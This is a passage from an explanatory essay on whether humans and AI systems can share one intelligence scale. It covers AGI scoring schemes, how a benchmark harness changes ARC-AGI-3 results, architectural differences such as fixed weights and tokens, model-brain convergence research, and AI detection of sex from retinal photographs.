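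A bigger weakness is that few people have taken the tests that matter most. The three benchmarks that define fluid intelligence have no scores from the expert or top-performer tiers. The most skilled people with an ARC-AGI score are science and engineering graduates, who scored 98 percent. Experts rank above them largely because experts are assumed to be at least as good as generalists at everything, but an excellent chemist is not necessarily better at puzzles than another graduate. The three benchmarks that define agentic capabilities have no human scores at all. The forecasts of when AI systems will reach expert level depend on these thinly supported positions on the scale.

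The tiers are also less uniform than their names suggest. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the skilled generalist is one computer science student "who does not especially like mathematics" and who scored 40 percent. The domain expert is a university student who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 90 percent. For two benchmarks in law and finance, the committee's score is the rate at which experts agreed with one another rather than a test result.

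The calculation also assumes measurement invariance, meaning that each benchmark has the same weights for people and AI models. If a science question mostly requires recall from a model but reasoning from a person, the formula can't represent this difference, and 52 human scores are far too few to estimate separate weights. The index is still a better comparison than one number, since it can show a person ahead on one axis and a model ahead on another. The exact positions it gives people are much less reliable than its main finding that a single axis does not fit.

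### Marking AI against an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It divides these capacities into ten abilities, based on the hierarchy that John Carroll and other psychologists found in human test scores, and gives each a weight of 10 percent.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
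|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total, percent** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for storing memories mean that neither model could remember something from one conversation for later, such as a person's name or a new rule for formatting a spreadsheet. GPT-5's working-memory score of 4 contrasts with the near-perfect Wechsler results. Hendrycks and colleagues include memory for sounds, images and long videos, while the adapted Wechsler tests used only digits, letters and arithmetic.

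Each ability is worth at most 10 points. A model that solves problems no mathematician can solve gets the same 10 for mathematics as a well-educated adult. The total therefore measures how much of the human profile a system covers, but not how far it exceeds people in any ability. An advantage of the cap is that superhuman mathematics can't make up for a lack of memory.

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it ranks higher under any weights. But its overall score of 57 percent depends on the weights. If storing memories counted for 30 percent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44 percent. If the overall score were the lowest of the ten ability scores, GPT-5 would score zero.

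Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, but adding up points does not fit that comparison. They acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that a system could score 90 percent overall and still be badly impaired because it has no long-term memory. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that under equal weights a system with no long-term memory could still get nine points for speed.

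AI systems can work around some weaknesses. A model with no long-term memory can reread a huge transcript of its earlier work, and a model that misremembers facts can search for them. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of generality, because rereading takes a lot of computation and becomes unreliable when a task takes weeks. That is a good reason to test long tasks directly. But people also depend on notebooks and search engines, and we still consider them able to do the work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies another gap in the definition, which doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

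In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two scores on their project page, so the much stronger models released since GPT-5 have no official score. Outsiders could score them, since anyone can grade a system on the tasks in the definition, but two graders might not agree.

### Rating what each task demands

The Policy Lab's index compares test-takers with one another, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare them with an educated adult. ADeLe ("AI evaluation with Demand Levels") instead starts by rating the tasks. The ADeLe Team defined 18 scales for abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. Each scale has a written guide that describes problems at each level. The team uses these guides to rate how much of each ability a problem demands, then measures how often a model succeeds at each level.

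If a model solves nearly all reasoning problems up to level 3, half of those at level 4 and almost none above that, its reasoning ability is about 4. That score doesn't depend on how other models perform. The team concludes that AI can reason "but only up to a point", and that the scales show where that point is for each model.

The team used the profiles of 15 language models to predict which problems each model would get right. On the measure Hardy and colleagues used, guessing scores 0.5. The team's predictions scored 0.78 to 0.88 for new problems from familiar tasks, and 0.73 to 0.85 for new tasks.

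The ADeLe Team also raises a strong objection to factor analyses of AI models. Factor analysis cannot find an ability that every model in a generation has, or that none has, because the ability does not explain any differences between them. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero on long-term memory storage, so it would not appear as a factor among models like them, even though it is one of the largest differences between those models and people. A single scale that works well for AI models may therefore leave out the abilities that separate them from humans.

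ADeLe could in principle apply to people, animals and machines. But the team's account gives profiles only for language models from before March 2025, so it doesn't yet compare them with people. Such a comparison would also raise the problem of measurement invariance, because people wrote the guides based on theories of human thinking, and a problem that looks undemanding to a person can demand much more of a system that handles the material differently.

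### Should people and AI share a graph?

*Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* argues that people and AI have no coherent place on a one-dimensional graph. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 401 words when the author asked for exactly 269, and it needed hundreds of hours and a lot of help to finish a Pokémon game. The same model could program, speak dozens of languages and probably beat the author at guessing where a photograph was taken. The author can't imagine any upbringing that would produce a person with this combination of abilities.

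A commenter answered that language models process text in chunks called tokens, which don't match words. For a model, the task is more like asking a person to improvise a speech with exactly 269 words that start with T, without counting. This is a good defence of the model, but it also supports the author's argument, because it means the same instruction tests different things in a person and a model.

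Other critics objected that the failures did not last. OpenAI released its o3 model the day after the post appeared, and a commenter reported that o3 got the 269 words right. Another commenter quoted Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that people give too many wrong answers themselves to take much pleasure in a machine's mistakes. The critics were right that one failure is weak evidence about later systems. The author replied that it was surprising for a model to be about as good as experts at one task and useless at a closely related one.

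One critic asked whether a line on a graph would at least describe the long-term trend if AI came to surpass people broadly. The author still thought it would not. I think the critic is right, because nearly any weighting of abilities would rank such a system above people, but the graph is misleading for the period before that.

### The same model with two sets of tools

The newest results are still uneven, though this depends partly on how the test is run. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98 and calls it the ceiling. The best human result in the Policy Lab's data is 35 percent, on other FrontierMath problems. That is the combined result of about 40 experts and strong undergraduates, who worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access.

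Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 depends much more on the test conditions. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes the benchmark as a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goal the player must work out without instructions. People can solve every game. Astra scored 62.7 percent with one *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9 percent with another.

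ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also uses two features designed by OpenAI, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

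According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was at "none", 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. Keeping track of earlier work helped Astra more than thinking longer at each step.

A 37-point gap between Astra and people therefore almost disappeared without any change to the model. In the Standard harness, Astra was like a person who forgets their train of thought after every move and has to rely on notes. People who play the games don't have this handicap, so the adapter seems to match human conditions more closely. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

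Comparing AI models with one another requires the opposite choice. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent under that harness, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its results. Strands Agents claims that its harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16 to 99.95 percent, but the company was testing its own product, so this is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's results.

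A harness can also help a model too much. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning gives it something that people already have, but if the harness contained hints about the games, the score would measure its programmers' knowledge of the games. A score therefore applies to a model together with its harness, and a comparison with people has to specify what each side may use.

The choice of questions can also create a gap. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, excludes any question that a leading AI model answered correctly in testing (University of Sydney, 2026). GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent on the finished exam, and o1 scored 8 percent.

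Suppose a person and a model each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, including 25 that both get right. If someone removes every question the model got right, the model scores zero on the remaining 50, while the person gets 25 right. Removing the questions the person got right would reverse the result.

ARC-AGI-3 has a milder form of this problem, since its designers wanted games that people can solve and AI models can't. Its human score is 100 percent partly because of that choice. Such a benchmark is useful for finding weaknesses in AI models and checking whether developers have fixed them. But the gap between its human and AI scores does not measure how far AI is behind people in general, just as a near-perfect score on FrontierMath does not measure how far AI is ahead.

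## The space of possible minds, and how AI systems and brains are built

The same AI system can solve research-level mathematics and lose its train of thought between moves in a game. Test scores can show both results, but they don't explain how one system can produce them. Much of the explanation is in the system's *architecture*, meaning how a mind is built: its parts, its memory, and how it learns and computes. The *space of possible minds* is the set of all ways a mind could be built, and human minds are a small part of it.

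### A map with people as a dot

The phrase "space of possible minds" comes from the British philosopher Aaron Sloman, who published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" in 1984. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes in this space the minds that have arisen on Earth, minds that could have evolved but never did, extraterrestrial minds and every kind of AI that people might build.

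*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) reports that Sloman expected many discontinuities among possible minds, rather than a smooth continuum or a simple division between things with minds and things without. He wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do and then explain those abilities by how the minds work. Discontinuities alone don't rule out a single scale, since whole numbers have gaps between them and can still be put in order.

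Eliezer Yudkowsky drew the best-known map of the space of possible minds in 2008. In Yampolskiy's description, a tiny circle in one corner contains all humans, a slightly larger one contains all biological life, and the rest of the map contains every other possible mind. The map lies within a larger space of optimisation processes, which includes natural selection because it produces eyes and wings, though it is not a mind.

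Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* warns against imagining AIs as a foreign tribe with customs to discover, because "AI" covers every possible mind outside the small region that humans occupy. If a design involves a billion yes-or-no choices, there are 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs, so a claim about every mind has that many chances to be false. These chances aren't independent, so the number is weaker evidence against such claims than it looks. For example, no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, however many programs there are. Arbital also allows that most minds may share some properties.

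Yampolskiy tries to define the space of possible minds precisely by treating every mind as software. A program is a string of zeros and ones, which can be read as a whole number, so one could list all minds in numerical order. To show that the list never ends, he imagines a mind whose favourite number is *N*, then a copy whose favourite is *N* + 1, and so on. He gets the same result by adding a delay of 1 nanosecond to each step of a mind's computation, then 2 nanoseconds, then 3.

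But infinitely many minds need not be very varied. Minds that differ only in their favourite number would get the same scores on nearly every test. Yampolskiy's list also puts all minds in a total order, by the size of their numbers, but a mind's place in that order is unrelated to its intelligence. A single scale of intelligence would have to order minds by what they can do.

Yampolskiy also quotes Ivan Havel, who proposed an "intelligence space" with a separate axis for every ability. Some axes would have units, some would allow only "better" and "worse", and others would allow only yes or no. A capability profile is a point in this space, and two very different designs can have the same profile.

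### Which minds training can reach

If human minds are a small part of the space of possible minds, there is no reason to assume that a machine will have the same mix of strengths and weaknesses as a human. A machine that is good at mathematics could be bad at remembering what happened the day before. But this doesn't show how different from humans an actual AI system will be, because developers don't pick designs at random.

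Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares arguments from the size of the space of possible minds to a creationist argument about proteins. Creationists argue that evolution could not have found a working protein because almost no random sequence of amino acids makes one. But evolution modifies proteins that already work. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96 percent similar, so evolution can fairly easily change one into the other, however many useless sequences there are.

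Developers likewise start from existing AI systems and from data that people produced. Suppose a design involves 20 yes-or-no choices, which gives 1,048,576 possible designs. A developer who changes one or two choices at a time can reach only 210 new designs in one step. Which designs come next depends on where the developer starts and which changes help, and neither can be inferred from the total number of possible designs.

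Gyges mainly disputes the claim that AI will almost inevitably kill everyone, which its defenders also support with other arguments. The objection about size is sound when applied to capability profiles, but it doesn't imply that AI systems will closely resemble people. Training on human writing is a good reason to expect AI systems to have human language and knowledge, but a weaker reason to expect abilities that writing barely records or that need parts the machine doesn't have.

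### Survival and next-word prediction

In his November 2025 essay *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that the most important difference between animals and language models is what shaped them. Animals had to survive in a dangerous world full of other animals. Language models learn to imitate human text, then to earn rewards on sets of problems, and increasingly to win the approval of users.

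Karpathy expects this to make models more uneven, because an animal that fails at any task may die, while a model that can't count the *r*s in "strawberry" faces no such penalty. He probably overstates how much survival pressure makes a mind general. People can typically repeat only about seven digits, presumably because their ancestors rarely needed to remember more. Human abilities also look balanced partly because we use them as the standard for judging unevenness.

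Models also learn from far more text than people do. By a common estimate, a child hears or reads fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many. Word counts leave out everything a child learns by looking and touching, but the amount of text helps explain why language models can produce facts from so many fields.

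In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested whether learning to predict the next word affects how a model does other tasks. They reasoned as a biologist might about Clark's nutcracker, a bird whose memory for places fits its dependence on buried seeds. They predicted that models would do better when the task was common, or when the text of the question or correct answer was probable, even where this should make no difference.

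One of their tasks was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about planning encoded with a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it produced a fluent sentence about the apocalypse.

| GPT-4's task | What varied | More probable | Less probable |
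|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | The input | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The variant of the game | 42% | 23% |

People also remember real sentences more easily than scrambled ones, but a careful person with a pencil could decode both by the same steps, whereas GPT-4 was partly guessing the likely wording.

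These results are now out of date. When McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it did much better, although its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 to 92 percent depending on how probable the answer was. A current model can also write a short program that decodes any shift exactly. McCoy and colleagues had focused on next-word prediction because it took up far more of the training than later stages. That reason has weakened as developers have expanded the later stages.

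### Words cut into tokens

Besides a lack of survival pressure, the way GPT-4 receives text is another explanation for the "strawberry" failure. Its software could split the word into the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model receives a number for each token instead of its letters. It must have learned how each token is spelled from other text, much as someone who has only heard a word has to learn how to spell it.

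Tokens can also affect arithmetic. GPT-3.5's software grouped digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 became 123, 456 and 7. If this number is added to a nine-digit number, its last group covers one column and the other number's last group covers three, which makes the columns hard to line up. Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse found in 2024 that adding commas, which grouped the digits from the right, raised the model's accuracy at addition by roughly 20 percentage points, though a person would have had little trouble with either format.

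Tools have largely removed this weakness in models that can use them, since a one-line program counts letters without error. Models that reason at length can also spell out a word before counting. But the model still has to recognise that a question needs one of these methods.

### Memory that stops changing

A language model's long-term knowledge is stored in its *weights*, also called parameters. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Anything new has to fit in the *context window*, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. A brain's connections change with use throughout life, so a person can still know on Friday what they worked out on Monday.

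Language models can have trouble using knowledge stored in their weights. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name celebrities' parents, and it was right 79 percent of the time. When they named the parent and asked for the celebrity, it was right 33 percent of the time. Models could usually reverse such a fact if it was in the context window.

Early language models could miss information in the middle of their context windows. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a question and 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. The model's accuracy was about 76 percent when that document came first and about 54 percent when it was in the middle, slightly lower than when it had no documents.

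Developers have since made context windows much longer. A good harness can also make up for some forgetting, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, although looking up a note is different from having learned what it says.

The case of Henry Molaison shows the difference between remembering events and learning skills. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus, to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hardly form new memories of events, yet over three days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised. By contrast, a language model with a file of notes can look up what it did, but practice has not changed its weights.

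*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) contrasts models, which need retraining on huge datasets to absorb new information, with teenagers, who learn to drive in about a dozen hours. That figure leaves out the some sixteen years teenagers have already spent learning to see, move and judge distances. But the contrast still holds after training ends, because a teenager keeps improving with every drive.

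### Computation before an answer

A language model produces one token at a time, with roughly the same amount of computation for each. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token does about 200 billion additions and multiplications to write "the", and about as many to write each token of the answer to a long sum. A person can spend anywhere from a moment to an afternoon thinking about a question.

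A model can do more computation on a hard question by writing more tokens before it answers. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues gave Google's PaLM model school math word problems. With the same weights, it solved about 18 percent after seeing examples that gave only the answers, and 57 percent after seeing examples that worked through the steps.

Developers have since trained reasoning models to work through problems without such examples. Models can now spend far more computation on hard questions than on easy ones, so this may be the difference between brains and language models that has narrowed most.

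### Speed and copies

Yampolskiy's minds with different delays would eventually give the same answers, but he notes that the faster ones would dominate in the same environment. Adults silently read about 238 words a minute, according to Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review, so reading 700,000 words without a break would take about 49 hours. A model with a large enough context window can process that many words in minutes because it handles many tokens in parallel.

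Thinking faster helps less when other steps limit how quickly a task can be done. Suppose a chemist spends 4 hours thinking and 6 hours waiting for reactions. Thinking 100 times faster would cut the total from 10 hours to just over 6.

A language model is also a file, so developers can copy it exactly and run thousands of copies at once, whereas nobody can copy a surgeon's skill into another surgeon. Yampolskiy argues that minds can't really be cloned, because copies start having different experiences and become different, as twins do. This argument applies to minds that keep learning, but copies of a model with fixed weights can have different conversations and still be identical when the next one starts.

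Repeated attempts can greatly improve results. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues tested an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on real programming problems. It solved 15.9 percent of them with one attempt at each, and 56 percent with 250 attempts at each, where one correct attempt was enough. Automatic tests could identify the correct solutions, which isn't possible for most legal or medical questions. Copies of a model also share gaps in knowledge, so a thousand copies are less varied than a thousand people.

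This makes it unclear what to compare. One copy of an AI system making one attempt may do worse than a programmer, while 250 parallel attempts may do better than the same programmer and finish sooner.

### Bodies and senses

Most of a language model's information about the physical world comes from descriptions of it. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and models rated about 4,400 words. The models' ratings were close to people's on qualities such as emotion, less close on the senses, and least close on movement, such as how much people use their hands or feet with something. Models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on visual qualities.

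Image and sound inputs have therefore supplied part of what was missing. Touch and movement are harder to add, because they need a robot and data about what happens when it acts. Mineault and colleagues adapt a classification that lists touch among the abilities AI researchers have rarely explored. A language model can describe how to tie a knot but can't tie one, simply because it has no body.

### What the training data leave out

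Architecture can't fully explain uneven profiles, because a single model, with the same weights, tokens and memory, can be strong at some reasoning tasks and weak at others. Mineault and colleagues attribute the unevenness to missing training data. Text rarely records the thinking that produced it. A published proof, for example, usually leaves out the abandoned attempts and how the mathematician noticed that they were failing.

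They call the missing abilities *cognitive dark matter*. These include monitoring one's own work, changing a failing strategy, lifelong learning, and understanding other people. They asked three leading models from late 2025, ten times each, to build an app with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. The models could code a working board but often included impossible positions. In one, it was White's move with Black already in check. An interactive version of Claude kept making such mistakes after feedback, although it could have checked the positions with a chess library it had already loaded.

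Mineault and colleagues accept that later models may fix this failure. For a more general measure, they use METR's time horizons, dividing the 80 percent success horizon by the 50 percent horizon. The ratio would be about 0.32 if every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake. It has been about 0.2 for models since GPT-4 and is about 0.04 for people.

Their formula starts from the task length at which each succeeds half the time, and gives the chance of success on tasks a tenth as long and ten times as long.

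| | Ratio | A tenth as long | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk of failure | 0.32 | 93% | 0.1% |
| Models since GPT-4 | 0.2 | 87% | 4% |
| People | 0.04 | 74% | 20% |

People's success falls much more slowly than models' as tasks get longer. Mineault and colleagues think this is because people notice and correct their mistakes, and that later stages of training have given models some of the same ability. They also find that the length of task that models complete half the time rose 240-fold, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Claude Mythos, while the ratio did not change.

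The human figure may also reflect differences in skill, since it comes from a pool of people who presumably vary in ability. Weaker workers will fail even on many short tasks, while the best will complete many long ones, so the pool's success rate will fall slowly as tasks get longer, even if nobody corrects a mistake. Differences in skill would also explain why people do worse than models on the short tasks in the table, which self-correction would not explain. The ratios are therefore weak evidence about what models lack.

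Mineault and colleagues propose training AI models on records of how people think, including eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain activity. They suggest starting with about 500 hours of brain data. They treat whether this would make the models' abilities less uneven as an open question, and nobody has yet shown that it would.

A limited amount of training could also make abilities uneven. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) models training as a fixed amount of adjustment divided among abilities, and proves that concentrating it on some produces uneven gains. Suppose each unit of training on coding or chess raises that skill by 1 point and the other by 0.5. Moving a unit from coding to chess then leaves coding 0.5 points lower. The loss would be a full point if chess training didn't improve coding at all, and zero if it improved coding as much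 as coding training does. The size of the trade-off in real models therefore depends on how much their skills overlap, which the proof doesn't establish.

### A network small enough to check

In a large model, it is hard to know which steps a task requires and whether the model carries them out. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) avoided this problem by training networks of only about 40,000 parameters on a game with known rules.

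Each round shows four weights placed in five slots. Only the total weight in slot 1 matters. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middle total leaves it unchanged. With the switch off, the next total in slot 1 has a 50 percent chance of being low, a 25 percent chance of being middle, and a 25 percent chance of being high. With it on, the chances of low and high are reversed. The network has to predict these chances from the rounds it has seen.

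After the network was trained, Tsiokos could read the slot-1 total from its internal activity on 97 to 98 percent of test boards, but the totals for the other slots on only 5 to 10 percent. Those other totals had been easier to read before training. In another version of the game, where any slot could matter, all five totals became readable on 88 to 95 percent of boards. The information the task needed seemed to stay in usable form while the rest faded.

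Their average error was tiny, but in some specially constructed sequences the predicted chances were off by about 25 percentage points, as they would be if a network had the switch in the wrong position. In a related set of three runs, 57 of 58, 289 of 328 and 87 of 87 misread boards had slot-1 totals at or right next to the boundaries between low, middle and high. As on Gans's bridge, a good average hid failures in a few specific places.

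Training could also destroy an ability. Tsiokos took a network that calculated every total correctly and trained it for one step on prediction alone. In three runs with a standard training method, the network then got only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test cases right. Gentler methods did less damage, and blocking the signal from the prediction task prevented it.

These networks are very small, with three runs per condition, and Tsiokos leaves open whether large models behave the same way. Developers also train large models on many skills at once. When Tsiokos kept training the networks on the totals alongside the predictions, they still got nearly all the totals right. The experiment is good evidence that unevenness can come from what a task rewards, even in a network with no tokens or context window.

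### Evidence that models and brains converge

Other researchers emphasise how much models and brains have in common. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings of brain activity from people reading or hearing sentences. For some recordings, activity inside the best models predicted nearly all the variation that any model could be expected to predict. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues showed that part of this success came from the test method. Brain recordings made close together in time resemble each other, and a simple measure of that closeness predicted some of the recordings better than the language models did.

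AI models also resemble one another. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that, as models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. They measured this by checking whether two models treat the same items as similar. Agreement between vision and language models rose with the models' ability, which supports the argument, but it reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so large differences may remain.

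*Centaur*, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues described in 2025, imitates human behaviour more directly. They further trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' models in nearly every experiment. The training also made its internal activity a better predictor of brain scans, although the training data included no scans.

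Critics led by Jeffrey Bowers found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, far more than people can. They also got it to give reaction times of one millisecond, far too fast for a human nervous system. Further training can bring a model's choices much closer to people's, but its architecture still lets it do things that no person can.

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more specific resemblance in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to *global workspace* theory, people can describe, hold in mind and reason with only a small part of what their brains process. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a deliberate plan to go shopping as an example of what falls within that part, and posture and breathing as examples of what falls outside it.

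Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar with a tool called the *J-lens*. It estimates how each pattern of activity inside a model affects what the model later writes, averaged over many contexts. This identifies the concepts that the model is ready to put into words, which the researchers call the *J-space*. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) reports that the J-space met all five of the researchers' criteria for a workspace.

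In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place the J-space in a band of layers in the middle of the model. They helped develop the theory that inspired the work, and Anthropic invited their commentary. They also spoke with a member of Anthropic's team during the research, and their questions led to some of the later findings. Their commentary is expert scrutiny, but other groups still need to repeat the result on other models.

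### Similar insides, different profiles

Even if the workspace result holds up, it would not imply similar profiles of abilities. Octopuses and people, for example, separately evolved camera-like eyes, in which a lens focuses light on a retina. But most octopuses seem to be colour-blind, and people have a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, which octopuses lack. The shared design explains why both can form sharp images, but it does not determine their other abilities.

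Even two nearly identical brains can have very different abilities. Most of Molaison's brain was like anyone else's, and two years after his operation he scored an above-average 112 on an IQ test, yet he could not remember the people who tested him from one day to the next. A language model could likewise have a workspace, as people do, and still be unable to learn from experience.

If a model and a person have converged on similar ways of grouping words and pictures, they will probably make similar judgements about which things are alike. There is much less reason to expect similar results on tasks that depend on other abilities, such as remembering last week's events or handling an object.

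The evidence also comes mostly from areas where models already do well. Mineault and colleagues found that the largest brain-imaging datasets mainly cover vision and language, and that other abilities appear mostly in small, short studies. Researchers who compare models with brains therefore have far less data on abilities where the two differ more, such as learning over a lifetime or changing a failing strategy.

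## Excelling at tasks people cannot do while trailing them overall

A system built differently from a brain can be worse than people at most tasks and still do something that no person can. Whether it ranks above or below people overall then depends on how much weight the scoring gives to that one ability.

Suppose people average 100 on each of ten tasks, and a system scores 40 on nine of them and 1,000 on the tenth. Its mean score is (9 × 40 + 1,000) / 10, or 136, which is higher than people's, but its median is only 40.

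A percentile is the share of people that a test-taker beats, so it can't go above 100 however good the performance. If an AI system beats 20 percent of people on nine tasks and everyone on the tenth, its mean percentile is 28, while a person at the median on every task averages 50.

| Scoring rule | Typical person | System |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 136 |
| Median | 100 | 40 |
| Mean, with no score counting for more than 100 | 100 | 46 |
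| Geometric mean | 100 | 55 |
| Mean percentile | 50 | 28 |

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so low scores pull it down sharply. To match people, the system would need a score of 640 on the tenth task under the ordinary mean, but about 381,000 under the geometric mean.

The best rule depends on what the ranking is for. If a person and the system share the work and each does the tasks they are better at, they score 100 on nine tasks and 1,000 on the tenth, for a mean of 190. They would still get 190 if the system scored zero on the other nine tasks. A different system that scored 99 on everything would add nothing to the person's results, although it beats the first system under every rule in the table except the ordinary mean.

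People may be unable to match a system at a task for several reasons, and more than one can apply to the same task. They may not perceive the information the system uses. They may understand the task but work too slowly or be unable to get through enough material. Or they may never develop the skill because it is no use to them. A Clark's nutcracker may starve if it forgets where it buried its seeds, but people have little reason to remember thousands of hiding places.

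### Information people do not see

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on these photographs and facts from the records of 284,335 patients. They tested the networks on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, the networks could tell which was which about 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

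The networks did much worse on other questions. They estimated age to within about 3.3 years on average in the larger group, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the group's average age every time. Given a smoker and a non-smoker, they picked out the smoker only 71 percent of the time.

The journal version appeared in 2018. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result for sex. Later groups confirmed that networks can do the task, though not always as well. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) reached 93 percent on the same measure in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild*, reached 80 percent with a more varied group of patients. According to *Comparing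 code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the network that Korot and colleagues trained classified 86.5 percent of photographs correctly at first but only 78.6 percent of those from an outside source.

The amount of training data seems to matter a great deal. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier results by the number of training images. The network that scored 97 percent was trained on about 1.8 million images and the one that scored 93 percent on about 174,000, while networks trained on only two or three thousand scored between 60 and 75 percent. A doctor who spent ten seconds on each of 1.8 million photographs would need about 5,000 hours, or nearly two and a half years of full-time work, and someone would have to supply the right answer each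 time.

Even human experts can't discern age from retinal scans, according to *Evolution of Oculomics*, a review of research on eye images. The review says the same about sex, but this is now too strong, because ophthalmologists can be trained to recognize it. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tested 26 ophthalmologists, who at first did no better than chance or a group of 31 non-experts. After training on features that a neural network had helped to identify, the ophthalmologists improved by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect.

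Some of the differences are also easy to measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* follows an earlier study by the same researchers, in which a simple statistical formula scored about 78 percent at judging the sex of young adults. The formula used known features, such as the angles of blood vessels and the colour around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. So at least part of the information was always visible, but doctors had no reason to learn to read it, because they already know their patients' sex.

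Image classifiers can also use patterns that people don't notice. In an *adversarial example*, a change too small for people to see makes a classifier mislabel an image. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote critics who compare such classifiers to a "Potemkin village", an impressive front with nothing behind it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued instead, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that the tiny changes alter real patterns that help to tell one kind of object from another.

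They define a *feature* as any rule *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. Suppose the label *y* is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is *useful* if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero, which means it tends to point to the right animal. It is *robust* if that average stays above zero after the most harmful change allowed to each image.

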